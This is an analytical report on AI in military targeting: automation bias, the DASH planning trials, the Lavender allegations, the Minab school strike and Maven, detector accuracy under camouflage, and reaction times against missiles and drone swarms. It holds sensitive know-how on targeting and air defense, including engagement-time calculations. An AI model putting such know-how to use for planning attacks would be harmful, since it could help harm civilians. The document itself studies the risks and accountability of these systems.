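A simple calculation suggests that participants deferred to the robot even when they remembered the symbol. If they guessed whenever they could not remember it, an accuracy of 70 percent means that they remembered about 40 percent of the images and guessed right on half of the rest. Random advice is as accurate as a guess, so following it only on the images they had forgotten would not have lowered their accuracy. Since their accuracy fell, they must also have given up answers that they had remembered correctly. Real memory is less clear-cut than this, but people evidently followed the robot despite having good evidence of their own.

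The robot alone would have been right about half the time, so people assisted by it did about as badly as a weapon under its control would have, and worse than they had done by themselves. But they could not look at the image again, and no army would knowingly field software that performs no better than chance. The result is most relevant to a system that has suddenly stopped working well, for instance because an enemy has learned to deceive it.

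### Machine-made battle plans

The US Air Force has tested AI at a later point in the targeting cycle, in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The task is to work out which aircraft or weapons should deal with a target once it has been recognized, and how. In September 2025, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said that in one comparison AI produced ten plans in about ten seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. He added that not all of the AI's plans were completely viable.

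The Air Force reported much better results from a later round, DASH-3. The best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people's plans. People took about 19 minutes, and the machines were up to 90 percent faster.

These figures suggest that the earlier weakness did not last long. They make the software look somewhat better than it is, because they compare the best of several tools with people in general. They also do not measure how often officers improved on the software's first choice by picking another of its plans.

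A valid plan can also be unlawful. A plan that matches the right missile to a building and routes it safely past the enemy's air defenses is valid in this sense even if the building is a school. The DASH results therefore support using AI to plan attacks more than they support letting it decide what to attack.

### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known allegations about AI-assisted targeting concern Lavender, the Israeli system that nominates people for attack. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published an investigation by Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said that the army approved wide use of the list after intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred nominations by hand and found that about 10 percent were wrong.

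The officers said they mainly used the 20-second reviews to confirm that the person was a man. +972 described the staff as often serving as a "rubber stamp" for the system, according to *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026).

The Israeli military denied this account, saying that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that attacking it would be lawful. No independent body has published an audit that could settle the disagreement over what the software did or how carefully people checked its output.

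If +972's sources are right, the reviewers caught very few of the software's errors. Checking that the target is a man stops a strike on a woman the software has nominated, but not a strike on a man it has confused with a fighter who has a similar name. In the earlier model's terms, f was about 10 percent and c was close to zero. Removing the human decision would have changed little in this case, because an autonomous weapon working through the same list would have attacked nearly the same people.

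Better machine perception would not have corrected most of these errors either. A camera over a house can show that a man is inside, but not whether he belongs to Hamas. That judgment was based on records of his contacts and behavior.

Some of +972's sources described bombs that struck a family home after the intended target had left. A weapon that checked for the target just before impact might have prevented some of the deaths in these strikes, but so might an analyst with live video and permission to cancel the attack. Even a correct identification would not have settled how many of the target's relatives an attack could lawfully put at risk, and +972 alleged that the army's limits were very permissive.

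### The strike on the Minab school

On February 28, 2026, the first morning of the American and Israeli war on Iran, cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 170 and 264 students were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. After the first missile hit, the principal reportedly moved the children to an interior prayer room and called their parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room, and a third landed soon after.

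Counts of the dead differ. Just Security gives at least 165 students, teachers and parents, and Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) gives more than 170. Iranian state media reported at least 168 dead children, according to Lyngaas of CNN. Later counts are lower. A UN fact-finding mission counted at least 156 dead, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). Bloomberg counted more than 150, including at least 123 children, according to Shrivastav's *Minab School Strike*. In November, O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gave 156, including 120 children, and called the strike one of the deadliest American attacks on civilians since the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655.

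The building had once been part of a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which still used other buildings on the block. Between 2013 and 2016, Just Security reports, a fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. The school had blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt, and it had had an online presence for years. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's entry for the building still labeled it as part of the base, and officers at Central Command, which ran the American campaign, reportedly used that entry to produce the coordinates for the strike.

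The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that at least one American analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 with a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times in the following years, but no one updated the entry.

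The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. American doctrine also provides for target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip this check for strikes on the first day of a campaign. It is unclear whether Central Command did the check.

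### Two accounts of the cause

In March, officials and former officials mostly blamed people. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article in the online newspaper Semafor, cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said that the compound had probably been on a list analysts had built over decades, and that the analysts had missed subtle changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to put it in the database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school. Klare notes that officials also told The New York Times that month that new technology was an unlikely cause.

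AI has a larger role in the September account, in which Bloomberg described the findings of the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry from interviews with officials who knew about it. According to Chennamkulath's (2026) summary of this reporting in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the inquiry identified outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Shrivastav writes that Bloomberg also pointed to drastic cuts in the teams responsible for protecting civilians.

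The AI was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines intelligence from many sources and helps staffs choose targets and weapons. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the intelligence about potential targets, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reports. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

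The two accounts agree more than their headlines suggest, since in both, people created the wrong entry and failed to correct it. They differ on why nobody caught the error before the strike, and Albergotti's article contains a possible explanation. People would normally have reviewed the target in the last day or two before the attack. If they had noticed something odd, they could have asked for computer vision software to compare old and new images of the site, but reviewers with only the outdated information had little reason to ask. If some of the staff also assumed that Maven would flag any problems, they were waiting for a warning, even though the image comparison that could have detected the change would run only if someone was already suspicious enough to request it.

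The failure at Minab differed from the one in Holbrook's experiment, where people gave up correct answers because a machine contradicted them. No one has reported that a machine gave the Minab staff a false reading of an image. Some of them apparently took the absence of a warning as evidence that the data were sound. Automation bias includes this error too, and better machine perception does not prevent it if nobody uses the system to examine the building.

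Accounts of how the school became a target seem to conflict. Klare describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate supervision, while Albergotti describes an old list made by analysts. Just Security raises the possibility that software may also have repeated the old label in a new format that made it look more reliable. The Pentagon's report might resolve these questions, but advisers to the defense secretary had told staff it would not be published until after the November 3 elections at the earliest, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The report was still unreleased on November 26, according to O'Connor.

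Legal assessments also differ. Just Security argued that failing to verify such an old entry violated the rule of precautions, but that such a mistake would probably not be a war crime, which requires intent. On September 17, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Iran (Lotz 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*).

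### Would an autonomous weapon have spared the school?

An autonomous weapon with the same data would probably have struck the school too. If Central Command had loaded a drone with the agency's map and sent it to find and attack the military buildings in the compound, the map would have marked the school as one of them. The error arose in the second phase of the targeting cycle, before any weapon was launched, so it would have been in the drone's instructions just as it was in the missiles' coordinates.

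An autonomous drone with a camera and software that recognizes playgrounds, school walls and children might well have turned away. But the painted walls and soccer field were already visible in commercial satellite images from 2018, so the same software could have found them from an office at any time in the next seven years or so. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that even an automatic comparison with Google Maps could flag such anomalies for a person to examine. For a fixed building, machine perception is most useful early, when staff can still ask questions and correct the database for every later attack.

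A final check by the weapon could still detect changes since the staff's most recent image, such as a family that has taken shelter in an empty barracks. This does not require an autonomous weapon, because software that can only call off an attack does not select targets. For example, a missile could fly to a building that people chose and turn away if it detected children there.

Just Security notes that it is not known whether anyone assessed the first strike before the second and third missiles hit, or whether all three followed a program set in advance. If they did, nobody could react to what the first explosion revealed, even though people had chosen the target. In that case, either a weapon that could reassess the scene or an officer with a live image and the means to divert the remaining missiles might have done better.

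Minab is therefore weak evidence for autonomy, but it doesn't show that AI-assisted humans target well either. The people involved had years to notice the school, public images that showed it, and a colleague's written note. If they had been as well informed as the technology already allowed, they would very likely have removed the school from the target list.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

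In another case from the Iran war, someone caught the error in time. On September 18, 2026, CNN reported that American forces had been preparing to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because they believed it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. According to Keating, the belief came from an "entirely false" report by an intelligence analyst who had used AI and misidentified the cargo. Military aircraft were already in the air when the mistake was discovered, and one of CNN's sources thought the incident had almost started a war.

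Keating calls this an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be right, but CNN did not establish how the analyst had used the AI or how the error was discovered. The AI may have invented the cargo, or the analyst may have misread an accurate summary. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts failed to question their sources long before AI. But AI, she said, makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the information comes from.

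An autonomous weapon acting on the same report would have been more dangerous. No camera can see nuclear components inside a closed container, so the weapon could not have checked the report itself. Boarding a ship also takes longer than sinking it, and somebody discovered the mistake in that time. This favors keeping people between a report and an attack, at least when the claim is surprising and there is time to check it, although one near miss can't show how often people would catch such mistakes.

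### Why these cases give no error rate

Nobody has published an independent review of all the American strikes in Iran, so the number of wrong ones is unknown. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Klare reports that the White House claims all of them were legitimate military targets, while The New York Times and others have documented the destruction of civilian facilities. An error rate based only on the wrong strikes that have come to light, such as one school among 13,000 targets, could therefore be too low.

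The errors that become public are also unusual. Minab attracted attention because so many children died there, but a mistaken strike on a warehouse with one night watchman might go unnoticed. Suppose outsiders investigate the 100 most notorious strikes in a campaign of 13,000 and find that 20 hit the wrong target. The error rate for the whole campaign would be about 0.15 percent if every other strike was correct, but it could be many times higher. Caught errors are even less visible, and the public learned about the Chinese ship only because people talked to CNN.

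Outdated data make the problem worse, because one cause can produce many errors. The Los Angeles Times reported that target data in Syria in the mid-2010s were sometimes 10 or 20 years old. If other entries for Iran were as old as the one for Minab, the school may be one of several similar mistakes, though it may also be the only one.

The reported figure for Lavender comes from a sample, but it measures nominations instead of strikes. Staff compared the software's output with their own judgment of who was a militant, which may have been wrong. The figure leaves out everyone who died because they were near a correctly identified target. It also has no baseline for how often the same officers would have chosen the wrong person without Lavender, so nobody can tell whether the software raised or lowered the error rate.

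Larry Lewis, who proposed the civilian-protection tools discussed earlier, told O'Connor that the biggest risk comes from failing to check the results afterward, more than from whether a person or a machine decides. Without such checks, he said, "you can't say whether your tools are making things better or worse".

Checking a random sample of strikes would be enough to start with. If investigators examined 300 and found that six were wrong, the true error rate would probably lie between about 1 and 4 percent. To compare assisted humans with an autonomous weapon, they would also need to know what the software recommended before anyone reviewed it, and which recommendations people rejected. An army could then estimate how many wrong strikes its reviewers prevent and how many valid targets they reject. Maven and similar systems already handle much of this information electronically, so the larger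 obstacle is probably finding out what each strike hit, either on the ground or from people who were there.

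## Which targeting decisions need human judgment of context?

The need for human judgment varies between targeting decisions because a human reviewer adds most when they know something the software does not. Suppose a drone films a canvas-covered truck parked beside a clinic, in a district where the enemy moves rockets by truck. Software can find the truck, but it is harder to establish what the truck is carrying and who is in the clinic. It is harder still to decide whether destroying the truck is worth the risk to the patients.

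### Following the truck through the targeting cycle

Decisions about the truck arise throughout the targeting cycle, and they depend on different things.

| Decision | Question about the truck | What the answer mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Set objectives | Are supply trucks worth attacking in this campaign? | Value of the attack |
| Detect and classify | Is it a truck, and what model? | Sensor data |
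| Check the intelligence | Does the enemy use it, and for what? | Stored intelligence, the driver's intent |
| Estimate civilian harm | How many people would an attack kill in the clinic? | Sensor data, stored intelligence, weapon effects |
| Decide whether to attack | Would those deaths be excessive? | Value of the attack, expected civilian harm |
| Carry out the attack | Has an ambulance pulled in beside it? | Fresh sensor data |
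| Assess the result | What burned, and who died? | Sensor data, reports from the ground |

In the NATO process that Ekelhof describes, staffs check the intelligence in two steps. In the first, called vetting, they check whether the intelligence is correct and whether the target does for the enemy what they believe it does. A sharp image of the truck is little help if the enemy sold it to a farmer last month. The outdated database entry behind the Minab strike was a failure of this kind. In the second step, validation, they consider whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law, and what would happen if the force did not attack.

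A target's importance may depend on its relationship to other targets. Destroying a truck could save many lives if it is the only one supplying a launcher that is shelling a town, but may achieve almost nothing if ten other trucks make the same trip. Ekelhof notes that a staff can take many months to work out how an enemy's systems fit together.

Software already does much of the calculation in the later steps. Ekelhof mentions DCiDE, a program that estimates collateral damage, and the Maven system can identify available weapons and calculate flying times, according to the Ukrainian site Hvylya. Better sensors could improve a count of the people in the clinic from "between five and thirty" to "eleven", but the commander would still have to judge whether eleven deaths would be excessive for one load of rockets.

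After the attack, a drone can easily confirm that the truck is burning, but someone may have to go to the clinic to find out who died inside.

### How well machines recognize vehicles

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are out of date, though critics still cite them as if they described current software. In late 2017 the first version went to the Middle East to analyze video from small reconnaissance drones. A week into combat trials, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow.

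Two European studies from 2026 give newer results, though neither tested a system in military service. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. They scored it from 0 to 100 by mean average precision, which depends on how well a detector finds each vehicle, names its type and outlines it, so the score is not the percentage of vehicles identified.

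| Test photographs | Trained without camouflage | Trained with artificial camouflage added |
|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| All camouflage | 56.8 | 69.9 |
| Branches and other foliage | 54.1 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| Multi-spectral covers | 75.4 | 70.9 |

For the second column, the researchers used an image-editing AI to paint camouflage onto photographs of bare vehicles, which made up a quarter of the training images. The detector regained about 44 percent of the performance it had lost to camouflage, although it had trained on no real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. The edited images did not help with multi-spectral covers, a specialized military material that the image-editing AI could not imitate well. Another version of the detector, tuned on 14 examples of these covers, scored 79.8 on them but did worse on camouflage overall.

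These were close-up photographs taken from the ground, and the vehicles were still plainly visible. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart, such as two tanks under the same netting. Detection from a drone at altitude is a more basic problem, because a vehicle may occupy only a few pixels. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on military footage that none of them could have seen in training. On small objects filmed from the air, no detector scored above 10 out of 100.

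That score understates how good the detectors are for military purposes. Some lost points for outlining a tank without its gun barrel, which would hardly matter to an analyst. The detectors had also been trained on civilian images. On a more lenient measure, extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities raised one detector's score on aerial images from 17.5 to 27.1. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial, so an army with a large archive of its own footage should do considerably better. Neither study tested people on the same images, so they don't show whether an analyst would have recognized more of the vehicles.

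The two studies show that a detector's performance depends heavily on how closely a scene resembles its training data, and an enemy can change the scene. They also show that engineers can quickly restore some of the lost performance. This kind of software can easily detect the truck beside the clinic when it is in plain view, but detection is harder if the driver has covered it with branches.

### A correct detection can still lead to a wrong strike

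Liezenga and colleagues put tanks, cars and vans into a single class called "vehicle", and note that a human operator would still have to judge whether a detected vehicle was a threat. For example, during the 2019 American raid in Syria on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle carrying a farm worker and two friends. A ground commander then called in an attack that killed the friends, and the worker lost his right arm. This account comes from Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars. The American military rejected the worker's claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

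If the account is right, the software correctly found a vehicle, and a person was wrong about the people inside. A more accurate vehicle detector would not have prevented that mistake.

Shabibi (2026) says in the original report, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Shabibi also found that American strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there, although policy changes contributed. Because there were more strikes, the rise in deaths does not show whether Maven made individual decisions better or worse.

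Some autonomous weapons treat a visible object as a sign of military purpose. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, describes a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, by drones trained to target fuel canisters. The canisters were near a gas station. One drone went off course and killed three civilians who were running for shelter. The immediate cause was a navigation error, not a false identification. But even a drone that flew perfectly could not have told from a canister's shape whether the fuel was for a tank or an ambulance. Moffett argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime.

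### Three schemes for dividing the work

In a 1951 report on air traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues listed what people and machines each do better. People were better at recognizing patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts at the right moment, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, calculating, and doing many things at once. On Fitts's list, a person would find a truck in a video and a machine would calculate a bomb's path. Software has since taken over much of the pattern recognition, so a division of labor based on such a list has to change as machines improve.

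Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a more flexible scheme in 2000. They divided a task into four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. For decisions, they used a ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 4 it suggests one option, such as attacking the truck. At level 5 it attacks if a person approves, and at level 6 it attacks unless a person vetoes the attack within a limited time. At level 10 it acts on its own and ignores people.

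Levels 5 and 6 correspond to having a human in the loop and on the loop, respectively. Designers can set the level for each function separately, so an army could fully automate the search for trucks and the missile's final guidance while leaving the choice to attack a particular truck at level 2, where the computer only lists the options. Parasuraman and colleagues were more cautious about automating decisions than about automating the handling of information when mistakes could have severe consequences.

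Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who worked on the Pentagon's original autonomy policy, focused on what the person contributes. In a 2016 article, Scharre distinguished three human roles:

- As an essential operator, the person does something the weapon cannot do without them, such as steering the camera toward the truck.
- As a moral agent, the person judges whether the attack is right, given the patients in the clinic.
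- As a fail-safe, the person steps in if the machine fails or the situation changes, for example if an ambulance arrives.

Better machine perception can eliminate the first role without affecting the second. It both helps and hinders the third, because the machine fails less often but its supervisor gets less practice at noticing failures.

Scharre argued that teams of people and machines will usually outperform either alone, and called this "centaur warfighting." His main example, described in Sparrow and Henschke's *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), is C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Radar and computers aim the gun, which could fire without supervision, but a person must authorize each engagement to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. The machines supply speed and precision, and the person is supposed to handle unexpected situations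 and moral choices.

### Does cheaper prediction make judgment more valuable?

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay give an economic reason to expect people to remain important. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means using the available data to fill in missing information, including about the present, so "there are rockets under the canvas" is a prediction. Judgment means deciding what outcomes are worth, such as how much risk to the patients the commander should accept to destroy the rockets.

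When a product becomes cheaper, demand rises for whatever people use with it, as cheaper bread raises demand for butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that machine learning has similarly raised demand for judgment by making prediction easier. Someone must decide how to respond to each new prediction about a truck, for example.

They also describe an exception. If people can state in advance exactly what to do in each situation, one judgment can cover many cases, and a machine can apply it. A commander might decide that every enemy submarine in a certain area is a target. An attack near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, took this approach to an extreme. In 2024, ten drones that used AI to identify targets attacked a field there and killed at least two soldiers, according to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026). The drones' maker said that after a launch,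 "everything will be dead" in the area people have chosen. Someone had judged in advance that anything the software identified there could be attacked. That judgment may be reasonable for an empty field on the front line, but not for a district with a clinic.

Goldfarb and Lindsay summarize their view in a table with two dimensions.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Automation works well (logistics) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
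| **Difficult judgment** | People and AI work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

Decisions about the truck fall into several of these cells. Identifying its model from clear video falls near the top left. Working out what it carries falls at the top right if nobody saw it being loaded. Deciding whether to risk harming the patients is a difficult judgment however good the data are.

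The enemy can also move a decision from one cell to another. If an army's software never nominates vehicles beside medical buildings, enemy drivers will learn to park there. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect adversaries to respond to good predictions by changing the problem in this way. Someone then has to notice that the rule now endangers patients.

Their argument concerns the value of judgment, but an army may not supply more judgment just because it has become more valuable. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models, and 5,000 afterward. If a staff gave each target ten minutes of thought, it would need about 104 people on eight-hour shifts instead of 21. An army that did not add those people would have to consider a smaller share of the targets or think less about each. Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter whose account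 GZERO Media relays, says that the ability to verify targets is eroding.

### AI that reasons about context

Goldfarb and Lindsay, writing before today's language models, said that people would have to interpret the context because machines lack any understanding of why their predictions matter. A current AI system can process the video of the truck, a month of intelligence reports, the clinic's opening hours and the commander's written guidance. It can then flag that the truck comes every Tuesday, when the clinic vaccinates children, and may be delivering vaccines.

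Much of what people call judgment of context is prediction by Goldfarb and Lindsay's definitions. What the truck carries, why the driver stopped there and how many patients are inside are questions of fact. AI should answer them more accurately as it improves, if it has the relevant data. Judgment in their narrow sense covers only how to value the possible outcomes.

AI can do part of that too. It can apply written priorities to cases their author didn't foresee, and it could learn from a commander's past decisions to predict what the commander would choose. But priorities change during a campaign. A load of rockets is worth more to the enemy the night before an offensive than a week after it, and a commander may not have told anyone, or entered into any software, that an offensive is coming.

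More recent writers have nevertheless reached similar conclusions. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, add that war may lack both good data and clear judgment. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, argues that nobody can rely on AI for judgment, partly because adequate data are often unavailable and enemies plant false information. But missing and false data mislead people too. They are a reason to prefer a human decision-maker only if that person can get better information, for instance by telephoning the clinic, or is more willing to wait.

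### The case from ground combat

Ramos, the former platoon leader whose Rangers fired on the wrong location in 2009, argues that AI cannot judge intent as soldiers do, and that more data and computing power will not change this. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little they could misidentify. A city street in wartime is full of rubble, burned-out vehicles and frightened people, and the enemy is trying to blend in. A child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Someone at an upstairs window may be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot. Ramos says soldiers infer intent from behavior and social cues, while a computer compares pixels with statistical patterns.

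Ramos is right that recognizing a child is only the first step in the decision. Whether the child is hiding or planting a bomb is also a question of fact, and a machine that answered it correctly more often than soldiers do would protect more children, even if it did not understand what a child is. Describing how the machine works cannot show how often it would be wrong. In the firefight Ramos describes, experienced soldiers misjudged the kind of confused scene that they are supposed to judge better than a machine.

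The argument is stronger as a claim about present conditions. Recordings of people planting bombs are much rarer than photographs of trucks, and if foliage can lower a detector's score by more than 30 points, deliberate deception about intent may reduce performance at least as much. A soldier on the street can also gain information by shouting a warning, moving to see the child's hands, or asking a neighbor. A drone with a loudspeaker could do some of this, but a missile in its last seconds of flight could not.

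Researchers could test this disagreement using body-camera and drone recordings of incidents where investigators later established what a person was doing. They would stop each recording just before the outcome became clear, and have soldiers, an AI, and soldiers assisted by the AI judge the same scenes. The results should count civilians mistaken for attackers separately from attackers mistaken for civilians. If the AI alone made fewer errors of both kinds, even in unfamiliar cities and against people trying to deceive it, Ramos's claim of a permanent limit would be hard to defend.

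### When AI directs people

In contrast to Scharre's centaur, Sparrow and Henschke predict that AI will increasingly do the thinking in military teams while people do the physical work. They compare such teams to a minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body. Machines have advanced faster at planning and analysis than at walking through mud, clearing a building or loading a gun. Amazon's warehouses already divide work this way, with software directing workers to the items they need to fetch.

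Sparrow and Henschke think soldiers could reach this point without anyone deciding that they should. An AI adviser that combines data from many sensors will often have more information than the soldier it advises, and a soldier who ignores it may endanger the whole squad. Soldiers then gradually come to treat its advice as orders. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that C-RAM, which Scharre presents as a model centaur, is already a minotaur, because the person who authorizes each shot is unlikely to contradict the machine.

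This forecast and Goldfarb and Lindsay's are both consistent with the economics of complementary goods, though they seem to contradict each other. Easier prediction raises the value of whatever must be used with it, which could be judgment, physical labor or new information. The economic argument alone does not show which of these will be scarcest.

Whether a human-machine team exercises human judgment also depends on what the AI tells people to do. Suppose the AI calculates that the canvas is the greatest source of uncertainty about the truck and sends two scouts to look underneath. The scouts supply evidence the AI lacks, and a commander can still decide what to do with their report. If the AI instead tells a gun crew to fire at a set of coordinates, and the crew never learns that there is a clinic there, several people take part in the attack without any of them judging it.

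Sparrow and Henschke acknowledge that the label depends on where one draws the boundary. A squad that takes directions from an AI is a minotaur, but the same squad may belong to a battalion whose human commander set the AI's goals. The experiments on human-AI teams offer little guidance here, because in nearly all of them a person received the AI's advice and made the final decision. To find out whether human judgment plays any part in the attack on the truck, one would have to ask who knew about the clinic and whether that person could have stopped the attack.

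## Does the speed of combat require full autonomy?

Sometimes an attacker forces the defender to act fast. A ship's crew must stop an incoming missile before it hits, which can leave no time for human approval. In other cases a commander chooses the speed and could slow down, for example after ordering a staff to strike 1,000 targets in a day when striking only 300 would lose nothing.

### The time available against a missile

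A sea-skimming missile flies a few meters above the water, so the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar until it is close. If the radar antenna is *a* meters above the sea and the missile is *m* meters above it, the missile comes into view at a distance, in kilometers, of about

4.12 × (√a + √m)

For an antenna at 30 meters and a missile at 5 meters, this gives 31.8 kilometers, which matches the figure on the engineering site RF Essentials.

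The crew cannot spend all the remaining time deciding. Suppose the ship's interceptor averages one kilometer per second and must hit the missile at least 5 kilometers from the ship. Suppose also that the radar and launcher take 10 seconds to react, the figure in a textbook example from Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem*.

| Speed of the missile | Time from horizon to impact | Time left for a human decision |
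|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.9 | 104 seconds | 73 seconds |
| Mach 2 | 47 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Mach 3 | 31 seconds | 11 seconds |

These are best cases, because the radar may not pick out the missile as soon as it clears the horizon, and the last column allows no time for a second shot if the first misses.

Trained crews can act within such times. The destroyer USS Carney spent months shooting down Houthi missiles and drones fired from Yemen. Its commander told reporters that an engagement with an anti-ship ballistic missile took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds", according to Stancy's *Inside the USS Carney’s harrowing and unprecedented deployment*. The commander also said the crew acted instinctively, using responses planned in advance. In nine seconds, a sailor can confirm that a situation matches one the crew has rehearsed, but has little time to check whether the radar is wrong.

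Unlike the Carney's crew, the crew of the frigate USS Stark was not expecting an attack in May 1987, when an Iraqi jet fired a missile at the ship from 22.5 nautical miles away. The crew had two minutes to respond, according to the naval history site Station HYPO. A lookout saw the launch but mistook it for something on the surface. With a minute left, an officer allowed the crew to put the ship's last line of defense, an automatic gun called Phalanx, on standby. The lookout then reported an incoming missile, but nobody passed the report to that officer before the missile hit. The gun might have fired in time if it had already been in automatic mode and the missile came from a direction it could cover.

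### The time available against a drone swarm

Drones are much slower than missiles, but many can arrive together. Suppose 20 drones approach a ship at 250 kilometers per hour. The ship's gun has a range of 1.5 kilometers and needs two seconds for each drone, so it can destroy at most ten before the rest arrive. An operator needs five seconds for each approval. The table shows how many drones the gun destroys.

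| Distance at which the radar detects the drones | Gun fires automatically | Operator approves the whole group at once | Operator approves each drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 km | 10 | 8 | 3 |

If the radar detects the drones 5 kilometers away, the operator can approve ten of them before the first one comes within range, so requiring human approval does not weaken the defense. If it detects them only at 1.5 kilometers, approving them one by one is disastrous. Approving the group in a single decision restores most of the defense's effectiveness, although the operator might then overlook a friendly drone among the attackers.

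Better machine perception can reduce the need for autonomy by warning people earlier. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff made a similar point in 1988 about Aegis, a combat system that links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Its long-range radar gave operators more time to gather data and make considered judgments, although a ship close to an enemy airfield lost much of that advantage.

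### How people limit automatic defenses

Navies and armies have long dealt with fast attacks by making some decisions in advance. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defenses and traced the first such system to the Second World War. These systems generally identify threats by speed and trajectory.

| System | What people decide | What the system does |
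|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | When to switch on automatic mode, and what range of speeds counts as a threat | Fires at objects that are approaching, within those speeds and on course to hit what it defends |
| Aegis | Which mode to use, with full automatic mode only for self-defense against anti-ship cruise missiles | Tracks many objects at once and, in that mode, engages the missiles |
| Iron Dome | Whether an operator must approve each launch, depending on the threat | Predicts where each rocket will land and whether it is worth intercepting |

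Crews also enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, which the system uses to mark zones where it is safe to fire. A commander decides when to activate the system and can stop it. But in automatic mode, Phalanx can detect and engage missiles without immediate human supervision, according to Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the British Parliament. Because the supervisor has only seconds to intervene, their most important decision is whether to switch that mode on.

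These weapons are autonomous by the definition used throughout the debate, but *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organization PAX, notes that they have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than other autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* points out that older defensive systems were often fixed in place, with an operator nearby and a fixed description of what they could attack. They also usually target munitions, which carry no people. A missile flying toward a warship at twice the speed of sound, five meters above the water, is easy to distinguish from civilian objects, but a launcher in a village may look like a farm truck.

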